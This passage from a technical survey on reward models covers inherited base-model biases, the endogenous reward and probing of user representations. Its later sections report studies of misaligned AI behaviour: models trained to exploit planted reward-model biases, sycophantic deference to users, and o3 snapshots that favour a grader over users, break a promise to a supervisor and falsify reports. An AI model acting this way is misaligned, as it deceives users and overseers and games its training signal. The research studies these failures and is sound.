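That figure is not a general threshold. The researchers also trained a reward model from a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, and it leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's. The lean did not shrink during training, and the gap with Llama remained after 106,000 comparisons. Reward models that Yang and colleagues built in 2024 still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. But their training method was designed to preserve the network's ability to generate text and may have preserved the bias as well, so their models are weak evidence of what ordinary training on that much data would do.

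The design of the controlled runs could also affect the number. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training every weight might erase more of what the network started with. However, the runs tracked only two values and used small models. The gap in implicit reward grows with model size, so larger models could need more data.

The result means that the starting model can influence the policy in preference training through both the KL penalty and the reward model. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model. The reward model is meant to reflect what raters want, but its scores also partly reflect its own base model. Loosening the penalty would weaken only the first influence. If the policy and the reward model come from different model families, the policy could pick up values from a base model it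 was not built on.

### What pretraining saves in labels

A reward model could inherit useful information as well as biases from its base model, leaving less for it to learn from raters. In an early attempt to exploit this at Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage between ordinary pretraining and training on raters' comparisons, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In this stage, called *preference model pretraining*, the network learned from millions of pairs taken from public websites, such as a popular and a less popular answer on the forum Stack Exchange, or a Wikipedia passage with and without vandalism.

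They then trained the models on small datasets covering summaries, common sense and ethics. With 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy in models above about a billion parameters, but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller. All the models had already been pretrained on 400 billion tokens, so the experiment measures what the extra stage adds to ordinary pretraining and does not test a model trained from scratch.

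Inherited preferences can increase the number of labels needed as well as reduce it. Askell and colleagues trained the network either to rank the website texts or only to label each one good or bad. The good-or-bad labels transferred better, by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers' explanation was that the network often has to unlearn a ranking learned from forum votes when the next raters rank things differently, which fits well with the later work on inherited values.

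*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scaled the extra stage up to 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. One test measures whether a reward model rejects polished answers that contain errors or miss the point. A 7-billion-parameter model that went through the extra stage and then trained on 7,000 comparisons got 86.6% right. The same model without the extra stage got 83.4% after training on 800,000. The two sets of comparisons differ in more than size, so this doesn't measure exactly how many comparisons the extra stage replaces, but the number is large.

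The gain was much smaller for people's subjective preferences. In predicting which answers users of a public chatbot comparison site had chosen, the extra stage added 1.6 points with 7,000 comparisons and 0.6 with 800,000. More forum data did not steadily improve results on tests of this kind, perhaps because the raters cared about style, such as length, in ways that conflicted with the forum votes. A model that Wang and colleagues trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted users' choices as well as one trained on all of Stack Exchange, so what carried over from the mathematics board was probably not mainly knowledge of what chatbot users like.

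Some recent reward models use no human comparisons. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to score the real continuation of a web document above text from elsewhere. Training on only 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical text improved the models' results on standard benchmarks. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a single linear layer on a frozen network to score an image's true caption above an altered one, such as a caption that calls a red fence blue. The largest version matched or beat GPT-4o as a judge on three benchmarks. Noticing that a caption gives the wrong colour requires no knowledge of the person reading it. A reward model that needs few labels may therefore have inherited knowledge of the world and of language more than knowledge of people.

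Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, measure the saving in human labels more directly. They trained a linear probe on a frozen language model with 500 labelled comparisons, used it to label 50,000 more and trained a policy on the result. On HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, this worked about as well as training directly on 1,000 to 2,500 human labels, as judged by another language model. The method therefore reduced the number of human labels needed by a factor of two to five. Probes on pretrained-only networks were about as accurate as probes on preference-trained networks, which again satisfies the timing test.

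However, the signal is weak. The probes picked the preferred answer in HH-RLHF 57% to 62% of the time. Human annotators agree on only about 63% of these comparisons, so probes may not be able to do much better. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar accuracy of about 61%. An earlier version reported 84.5%, so such accuracies are easy to overestimate.

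Galatolo and Beloucif also found that later training can remove information of this kind. They studied preferences from a deliberately diverse group of raters. In a pretrained network, the average internal states for preferred and rejected answers were clearly different. After instruction tuning and preference training, the difference was much smaller or absent. A pretrained network may therefore hold information about more kinds of people than the finished assistant does.

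None of these experiments isolates what ordinary pretraining contributes. That would require a comparison with a network that lacks it. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) did this for a game-playing agent trained by imitation, using a design that would also suit text. Reward models that used the agent's features beat those with random features at every number of preference comparisons tested, and about 100 preference comparisons were enough for over 90% accuracy.

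### What cancels out between two base models

The work on "freedom" and "love" shows that reward models inherit a value bias from their base models, but a value bias is not the same as a model of people. Someone who calls freedom the greatest thing ever may still be bad at predicting what a friend would say.

A pretrained network gives "Freedom" a high probability after that question because of what people wrote in its training text, so the bias is plausibly information about people. But counting any such information as a human model sets a low bar. Christian and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models also tend to score common words above rare ones, and suspected leakage from pretraining there too. Few people would call a table of word frequencies a model of human cognition, even though it records facts about human writing.

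Another limitation of comparing base models is that it reveals only their differences. Suppose one reward model scores "freedom" at 4, "love" at 3 and "massacres" at −9, and another scores them at 3, 4 and −9. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves 1, −1 and 0. The models' strongest shared judgement, that massacres are far worse than love or freedom, does not appear in the result. If both models learned from human text that people abhor massacres, the comparison can't detect it. The differences that remain may be the least informative about people in general, since two models that disagree can't both be right about the same population.

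For the same reason, a shrinking gap doesn't prove that preference data has replaced what the networks inherited from pretraining. After 100,000 comparisons, the Gemma-based and Llama-based models could agree about agency and communion while still relying on everything both had learned in pretraining. The controlled runs also swapped the whole starting network, so they only loosely meet the intervention test.

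Comparing reward models with people helps show whether what the models share is knowledge about people. In 2025, Christian and colleagues compared the same ten reward models with data from a website where some 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they rank higher, from sliced bread to freedom of the press. On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the users, where guessing would give 50%. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Some of what the models share is therefore not knowledge about people, or at least not about these users, who were self-selected volunteers. For example, the users ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320th. Because these were finished reward models, their agreement with people could come from pretraining or from the raters' comparisons. Scoring the pretrained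 networks against the same human rankings would help to separate the two.

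## A reward function computed from a language model without preference labels

We can also test what a language model knows about preferences before preference training by computing a score from its predictions and checking whether the score is higher for the answers people prefer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a usable reward function, which they call the *endogenous reward*. Computing it requires no preference labels or further training. It uses one model, whereas the implicit reward in the previous section compares two.

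### From next-token probabilities to a reward

The argument relies on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which takes recordings of an expert and looks for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal or nearly so. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so each method adds an assumption about how experts choose actions.

Li and colleagues treat writing as a series of choices. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the choice a is the next token. They assume that the expert picks each token with probability

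P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/α) / (the sum of e^(Q(s, b)/α) over all tokens b).

Q(s, a) is the value of writing token a now, counting everything that may follow it. The constant α sets how random the expert's choices are, and an expert with α near zero almost always picks the best token. The task is to find the Q that makes the recorded text most probable.

Next-token training already solves this problem. A language model's last layer gives every token a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities with the same formula. Training adjusts the logits to make the training text as probable as possible, so the logits can serve as Q.

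The reward for a single token is its Q minus the value of the state it leads to:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(next state), where V(s) = α × log(the sum of e^(Q(s, b)/α) over all tokens b).

The probability formula implies that Q(s, a) = α × log P(a | s) + V(s). Each token's reward is therefore α × log P(a | s) + V(s) − V(next state). When these rewards are added up over a response, every V between the prompt and the end appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains, apart from a constant for the end of the text, is

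r(response) = α × log P(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how they rank. The endogenous reward therefore ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them.

Suppose a user writes "My cat died today" and the possible replies are "So sorry" and "Cats die". With invented probabilities and α at 1:

| Response | First word | Second word | Whole response | Log probability |
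|---|---|---|---|---|
| So sorry | 20% | 50% | 10% | −2.30 |
| Cats die | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | −6.91 |

"So sorry" scores 4.61 higher, whatever V(prompt) is, and under the Bradley-Terry rule that gap means a 99% chance that a rater prefers it. No rater has judged either reply; the ranking comes from how people respond to bad news in the training text. But "So very sorry" has a probability of 20% × 10% × 90%, or 1.8%, and scores only −4.02. It scores lower than "So sorry" because every extra word reduces the probability, though few people would think it a worse reply.

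### Predicting which answer people prefer

Li and colleagues scored pairs of answers with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and counted how often the better answer got the higher score. On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the endogenous reward was right 70.2% of the time, and the best of four trained reward models 70.1%. The same Qwen model, prompted to act as a judge, got 64.6% when asked whether an answer was good, 61.4% when asked whether the second of two answers was better, and 44.2% when asked for a score from 1 to 10. On Multifaceted-Bench, which covers a wide range of user-specific preferences, the endogenous reward got 59.3% and the best prompted judge 56.9%.

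The RM-Bench average combines very different results. The endogenous reward beat the trained models by more than 13 points on chat, but trailed the best of them by 4 to 6 points on each of mathematics, code and safety. On the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, while the judge that gave a yes-or-no verdict on each answer scored 57.8%.

The score also changes with instructions. Li and colleagues put a description of one of four fields before the prompts and tested each version on preferences from all four, using a dataset from *Everyone Deserves A Reward*. With the academic description, the score picked the preferred answer in 77% of academic pairs and 53% of entertainment pairs. With the entertainment description, it did so in 30% of academic pairs and 72% of entertainment pairs. The network therefore has information about what suits different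 readers, which is closer to a model of people than a fixed tendency to score "freedom" or "love" highly.

However, the score in these tests differs slightly from the one in the derivation, which gives every token equal weight. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, reasoning that early tokens influence what follows. In most of the tests, each token counted 5% less than the one before, so the first 50 tokens carried over 90% of the weight. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel. Adding 5 to every logit at one position in a response leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises V there by 5, so next-token training does not determine V. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which derives a reward from fine-tuning in a similar way, also finds that the reward is unique only up to terms of this kind. These arbitrary amounts can affect the weighted score. RM-Bench also had its own weighting,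 and a lead of 0.1 points could easily depend on that choice.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through preference training, which is a bigger problem for the present question. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), its developers trained it on over a million instruction examples, then on about 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human and automated preference labels. All of Li and colleagues' scoring tests used this model, so they fail the timing test. Qwen2.5's pretraining also involved preferences, since its developers included text written by earlier assistants and filtered that text with a reward model.

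Models with only pretraining provide cleaner evidence. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, showed two such models pairs of short stories, asked which was better, and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. In Li and colleagues' framework, this is the endogenous reward for a one-token answer. Both models preferred an intact story to the same words in random order in at least 80% of pairs. This is an easy test, but the models passed it without any preference training. The probes in the previous section used pretrained networks for a harder task, and picked the answer people preferred somewhat more often than chance.

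### The writers as experts

The derivation turns any language model into a reward function, but not necessarily one that reflects what people care about. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the writers of the training text were noisily optimal, meaning that they chose their words by the formula above to pursue some true reward. They prove that the endogenous reward then predicts preferences under the true reward, with an error that depends on how closely the model imitates the writers.

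This is an assumption about human psychology, like a choice rule, but it describes writers instead of raters and makes common answers good by definition. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the assumption that the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. That is reasonable for carefully written example answers, but much less so for the web. People also write spam and insults, and someone who writes an effective insult is optimising something its reader does not want. Raters judge answers as readers, so even if the method recovered the writers' goals perfectly, those goals could differ from what raters prefer.

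The mix of text also depends partly on engineers' choices. The Qwen team found that web data contain too much e-commerce, social media and entertainment content, often repetitive or machine-generated, and reduced the share of such content in favour of science and technology. Under the assumption, this would change the "expert" whose goals the method recovers, even though nobody's preferences had changed. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same derivation but interprets the reward as the logical consistency of the data, and the algebra is compatible with either interpretation.

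The guarantee is also loose. The error in the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is at most α × H × ε / 2, where H is the number of tokens in a response and ε is the largest gap between the model's log probability for any token and the expert's. With α at 1 and 200 tokens, a gap of 0.01 already allows an error of 1, the largest possible error in a probability. Next-token training reduces the average error over the training text, but ε is the worst case over all tokens, including rare ones.

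### Common answers and preferred answers

If the assumption were right, people would tend to prefer answers like the ones people write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, found little sign of this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written answers and scored each answer by how much the fine-tuning had raised its log probability. The score ranked human answers above Qwen's own in almost every pair. But on three sets of preference comparisons, it agreed only weakly with people's choices, and among answers of similar length the agreement fell to chance or below. People may write brief, informal answers themselves but want an assistant to be patient and thorough. This score compares two models, so the result doesn't directly test the endogenous reward, but it gives reason to doubt that how people write shows what they want to read.

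Typical and preferred answers overlap. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that annotators favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A log probability could therefore predict ratings partly because raters like familiar wording. A network can capture this fact about people without representing who is reading or what they need.

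A probability score can also help by identifying bad text. Nik Khah and Bahreini note that text sampled to be improbable is often incoherent, but that human writing is not the most probable text either. So a score might reliably reject nonsense and still be useless for choosing between two good sentences. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. They had three language models pick out the best-written sentences in 10,000 texts, then compared the average log probabilities of those sentences and the rest. The best sentences scored −1.11 and the others −1.08, so the reward was slightly higher for the ordinary ones. Human readers might have chosen different sentences as the best.

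### Training a model on its own predictions

Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model without instruction tuning, using a frozen copy of itself as the reward model. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They also proved an upper bound on how far the model falls short of the expert, which grows with the square of the response length before training and only in proportion to the length afterward. But comparing two upper bounds can't show that the trained model is better.

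A model can improve by learning from its own predictions, but any change has to come from making the policy less noisy. If the policy stayed as noisy as the theory assumes the expert to be, the original model would already be the best policy for this reward. Wang and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, a policy rewarded for log probability does best by always choosing the most likely next token. They call the resulting drift towards common, repetitive text *triviality bias*.

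The KL penalty only slows this down. For the unweighted reward with α = 1, the first section's formula shows that a fully optimised policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, the odds of "So sorry" against "Cats die" rise from 100:1 to 10,000:1. Li and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the power would be 101, although real training stops long before the policy is fully optimised.

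Some sharpening can be useful. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code halfway through a problem, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Wang and colleagues found that training on the endogenous reward improved a writing model's scores on eight of nine benchmark categories, compared with fine-tuning alone, though it reduced variety. They got better results in all nine by adding a bonus for words that became more likely when the model was fine-tuned on high-quality writing. The bonus added information about which texts someone had selected as good, which the model's probabilities alone had not supplied.

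The mathematics gains are weak evidence that the reward is informative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The endogenous reward raised it by 4.4, from a starting score that was already 63.0. Random rewards may have helped because the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on newly generated problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains its own results, and argues that random rewards mainly make the model more confident in what it already tends to write. The endogenous reward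 does this by design. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests, the endogenous reward added 4.8 points to a fine-tuned Qwen model's score but only 1.0 to a Llama one's.

### Whether ordinary preference training uses this information

The evidence supports the conclusion that a language model contains information that helps predict preferences before raters provide any preference labels. Most of this evidence comes from the models that were only pretrained, and Li and colleagues' derivation explains one way to extract the information. But preference training might not use it.

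In one literal sense, ordinary RLHF does use the endogenous reward. Expanding the KL penalty shows that the policy maximises the average of

r(prompt, answer) + β × log P_start(answer | prompt),

plus a bonus for keeping its answers varied. The second term is the endogenous reward with α equal to β, leaving out the part that depends only on the prompt. With β at 0.1, "So sorry" starts with an advantage of 0.46 over "Cats die", and the reward model has to favour "Cats die" by more than that before the trained policy does. This term would be present whatever the starting model had learned, though. A model that knew grammar and nothing about people would contribute one too, so the term does not show that knowledge of people affects the result.

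The reward model computes its score from the network's internal, or hidden, states instead of the logits, so it doesn't use the function that Li and colleagues compute. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show how much this difference can matter. They trained two kinds of model from the same starting networks and on the same preference labels: standard reward models, and models whose reward is the change in an answer's log probability during training. In one experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model learned this perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the standard models still ranked every pair correctly, while the log-probability models were right only about 2% of the time.

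Their explanation is that raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of others that would fit in the same place. Training a model to write "yes" can therefore make "sure" less likely, although both express agreement. Standard reward models avoid this because their hidden states represent similar meanings in similar ways. The difference was smaller in general chat, where the standard models got 75% of test pairs right and the log-probability models got 65%. On mathematics and code, which were unlike the training data, the log-probability models did better, getting 72% right compared with 62% for the standard models.

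Li and colleagues' reward isn't trained on preference labels, so it need not fail on reworded answers in the same way. But Razin and colleagues' results suggest that whatever a standard reward model inherits comes mainly through the hidden states. Success in scoring answers by their probability doesn't show how much a standard reward model takes from those states. The endogenous reward also replaces raters' comparisons instead of being combined with them. If both contain the same information, a reward model could learn it from the comparisons alone, and only the intervention test would show which source the model uses.

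## Whether training uses what a model already knows about its users and graders

Language models contain information that helps to predict people's preferences, but they don't always act on the information they contain. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives an example from pilot work. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote German chat messages, and they and two other models then judged whether a human or an AI had written each one. However the question was worded, no model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI, and the two that wrote them recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI. In six open models, probes of the internal states separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not.

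Information is *represented* in a model if someone can read it out of the model's internal states, and *used* if changing it changes what the model does. Researchers therefore have to intervene on information to show that a model uses it. They have intervened on what a model has inferred about its user and what it has learned about its grader, both of which matter for preference training.

### Reading and changing information about the user

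The probes in these studies are linear. A language model turns each token it processes into a long list of numbers, h. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(the user is an adult) = sigmoid(w · h).

Researchers fit the probe's weights w to conversations in which they know the user's age. *Steering* changes h rather than reading it, by adding N × v to h while the model is running. Here v is a direction, such as w, and N sets the strength. The later layers then compute from the changed h.

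Suppose h has only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum is 2.0, so the probe gives an 88% chance that the user is an adult. Subtracting four times the weights changes h to −0.4 and −2.2, and the probe now gives 12%. The edit was bound to lower the probe's estimate because it used the probe's own weights, so the test is informative only if we also check whether the model's answers change.

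Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did both with LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. Language models wrote several thousand conversations with users of different ages, genders, education levels and incomes. The researchers appended a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and trained probes to predict the attribute from the model's internal state at the last word. The best probes were correct on 94% to 98% of held-out conversations.

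For each attribute, they then wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards contrasting kinds of user and had GPT-4 match each answer in the resulting pair to the user it suited. With their best steering directions, GPT-4 matched 93% to 100% of the pairs correctly. Before steering, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When steered towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

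A second set of probes, fitted to the model's state at the end of the user's last message, was slightly less accurate than the first at detecting information about the user. But steering with the second set changed the model's answers more reliably, perhaps because the model generates its reply from that state. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on the information the probe detects.

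The written conversations were also a weakness. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) points out that users invented by language models often reveal their attributes through stereotypes, and finds that stereotyped content shifts a model's representation of a user who has never stated the attribute. Its own probes were trained on introductions that either name the user's group or give no information. But such probes have trouble with ordinary conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on explicit statements of this kind in three models. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new explicit statements but about 0.4 on natural conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

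Holmov and colleagues wanted to find the information that the model itself uses. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in a real conversation, such as the user's education or whether they were seeking the truth. A learned map then compressed the model's state after the conversation into 128 numbers, and a second map wrote those numbers into another copy of the model, which received no other information about the conversation. The researchers trained only the two maps, until the second copy answered the questions much as the first had.

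Editing these numbers in Llama-3.1-8B changed the model's answers about the user to the chosen value 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the full state by the same amount and 13% for a random edit. However, the edits also changed answers about untargeted attributes 37% of the time. More important for behaviour, editing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused a harmful request, even though the wording of the request stayed the same.

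A language model can use a model of its user even when its inferences about that user are wrong. For example, it does so when it mistakes a nurse for a poisoner and refuses to discuss doses.

Information about users also affects behaviour without any steering. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or a question about playground games, then asked for five film recommendations. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed every model's recommendations, while cues associated with White users changed none. When recommendations changed, the internal difference between the two conversations usually correlated with the size of the change, by up to 0.87. In three of the models, removing that difference could suppress the change,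 often more effectively than an instruction to ignore demographics. Removing the effect of one attribute while leaving another intact worked only for some models and attributes.

All these studies examined finished assistants, which could have acquired the information, or the habit of acting on it, at any stage of training.

### The same network before and after post-training

Comparing a pretrained network with its finished version helps to separate these possibilities. The closest comparison concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) looked for the components responsible for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It used science questions that the model answers correctly by itself but gets wrong once the user says "I believe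 the answer is (B)".

The components are *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers replaced each head's output at the last token with its output when the user stated no opinion, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the right answer. A few heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest early heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it (for example, "the lightest element" for hydrogen), so the heads do more than copy a letter.

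The researchers repeated the analysis on the pretrained version of the same model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, as were nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieving heads. The retrieving heads had almost identical effects before and after *post-training*, which covers all stages after pretraining, including instruction tuning and preference training. The early heads strongest in the finished model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 in the pretrained one, on a scale where 1 means that a head accounts for the whole change of answer. Choosing heads for their strength after post-training exaggerates their growth, but the correlation and slope that the researchers report for all early heads imply that the spread of effects also roughly doubled.

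This looks like an inherited mechanism for deferring to people, which post-training strengthened. But a pretrained model has no settled convention about who "I" and "you" are, so for this comparison the researchers replaced the user's opinion in both versions with a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", attributed to no one. The early heads of the pretrained network may carry what the text has already asserted, which helps predict text because writers rarely contradict themselves a line later. If so, pretraining taught the model to defer to the preceding text, and post-training turned this into deference to a user. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't show what preference training did by itself.

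Laubrock compared six pretrained models with their finished versions and found that post-training made the models' answers about who had written a text less sensitive to the truth, by 0.34 standard deviations on average. Post-training had the opposite effect on judgements of whether a statement containing a "not" is true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every pretrained model, but several of these models did not use it in their answers, and post-training corrected this. In the two models whose developers had released a version from each stage, the change in authorship judgements came during instruction tuning, before any preference training. Laubrock also cites a finding by Heidari and colleagues (2026) that one pretrained model already represented whether someone was testing it, and that instruction tuning strengthened this representation.

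Another of Laubrock's experiments shows how a little training can connect a model's answers to something it already represents. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the instruction-tuning data improved the model's judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But it made the model's judgements of chat messages systematically wrong, and the model tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. A probe fitted to the pretrained network's representations of news texts made the same error on chats. The added training seems to have connected the model's answers to an existing feature that worked for news but gave wrong answers on chats. This is good evidence that training can use information from pretraining, although the experiment used instruction tuning rather than preference training, and the information was more about texts than people.

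### Teaching a model what reward models like

Comparing versions of a model shows what changed, but researchers who want to choose what the model knew beforehand have to plant the information themselves. Marks and colleagues did this with facts about reward models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

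In the first stage, the model trained on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and to Python code whose variable names follow a convention that Python programmers avoid. Reward models also supposedly give lower scores to health answers that suggest seeing a doctor. The documents were not chats, and the model learned to predict their text, as in pretraining.

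For the second stage, preference training, Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which is simpler than the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that Marks and colleagues had used. They sampled several answers to each prompt, some of them under instructions to exploit the reward model, which served only to make the answers more varied. Another language model, acting as a classifier, counted how many of the described biases each answer exploited, and the researchers paired the two answers that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest. They held out five biases and removed every example in which the classifier found that one of the five had applied or could have applied.

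Preference training made the model exploit both the rewarded biases and the held-out ones more often. The comparisons contained almost nothing about the held-out biases. Chocolate in a salad dressing has no obvious connection with a way of naming variables, apart from the documents' claim that reward models score both highly. The training seems to have used that connection. If the documents had described other biases, the same kind of training would presumably have produced other habits.

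The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on the high-scoring answers alone, it exploited the rewarded biases more but the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents. They suspect that their filter was imperfect. If some of the remaining answers could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, fine-tuning on them would teach the model to avoid that bias. In a comparison, both answers usually lack the held-out habit, so the comparison neither rewards nor penalizes it, and the better answer differs from the worse one in the general practice of exploiting biases.

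One objection is that the model learned to do whatever odd things the documents mentioned, and that reward models were irrelevant. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by giving their replication news articles that attributed a new preference, such as one for bullet points, either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. They then asked it about an unrelated article. The replication followed the reward model's preference only slightly more often than preferences attributed to others, with largely overlapping margins of error. In the original model, built on Anthropic's Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The objection therefore has some force against the replication, but less against the original model.

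This design is valuable because the information was in the model before preference training began, just as a human model learned in pretraining would be. The design does not include a second copy of the model that read documents describing the opposite biases and then went through the same preference training.

### Opposite facts about the same grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two opposite sets of documents to measure *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that the model acts on. In one example from the shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata mentions a grader that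 rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reasons that it should output an even number and returns 4.

A model's knowledge of its graders is usually hard to detect, because graders mostly reward what users want. Stating an unusual grader preference in the prompt is unreliable, since a capable model may disbelieve it or realise it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the model about such preferences by training it on synthetic documents. The documents describe what a party rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model can't imitate behaviour it has read about.

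Højmark and colleagues first tried planting one preference at a time, but this failed. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law requires list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. It makes results from a single planted preference ambiguous, because a model that writes what the grader likes may have inferred that users like it too.

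The solution was to plant two conflicting preferences in each of two copies of the same model. In one copy, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and in the other the preferences are swapped. The measure is the *grader gap*:

rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't.

If a model writes comprehensions 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap of zero. The researchers tested the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party, and it generally identified that party. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on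 three of four kinds of task. The original model already leaned towards the grader before this training.

The researchers then applied the method to four snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU law. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the average gap between the grader and each other party grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. It grew clearly on two of the four main tasks, but the evidence on the other two was mixed. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

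Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the rise, including longer reasoning and the possibility that later snapshots absorb the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for it. The steady gaps between users, leadership and EU law also count against better absorption, but only in part, because a model that favored neither of two parties would show no gap however well it had learned their wishes.

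The starkest results come from a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then can't finish its work without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set described the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
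|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before reading any of these documents, the late snapshot already broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

A probe might have found information about graders in both snapshots without revealing that the late one depended on it far more. The two copies in each comparison start from the same weights and go through the same kind of training, but differ in which party wants what, so comparing them shows the effect of that information. Steering also supports causal conclusions, but it changes the model's internal state in a way that may affect several things at once. With planted documents, the model has to recall the information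 and apply it through its ordinary processing. One set of documents could still be more believable than the other, which would bias the size of a gap, but Højmark and colleagues point out that this can't explain why the gap grew between snapshots given the same documents.

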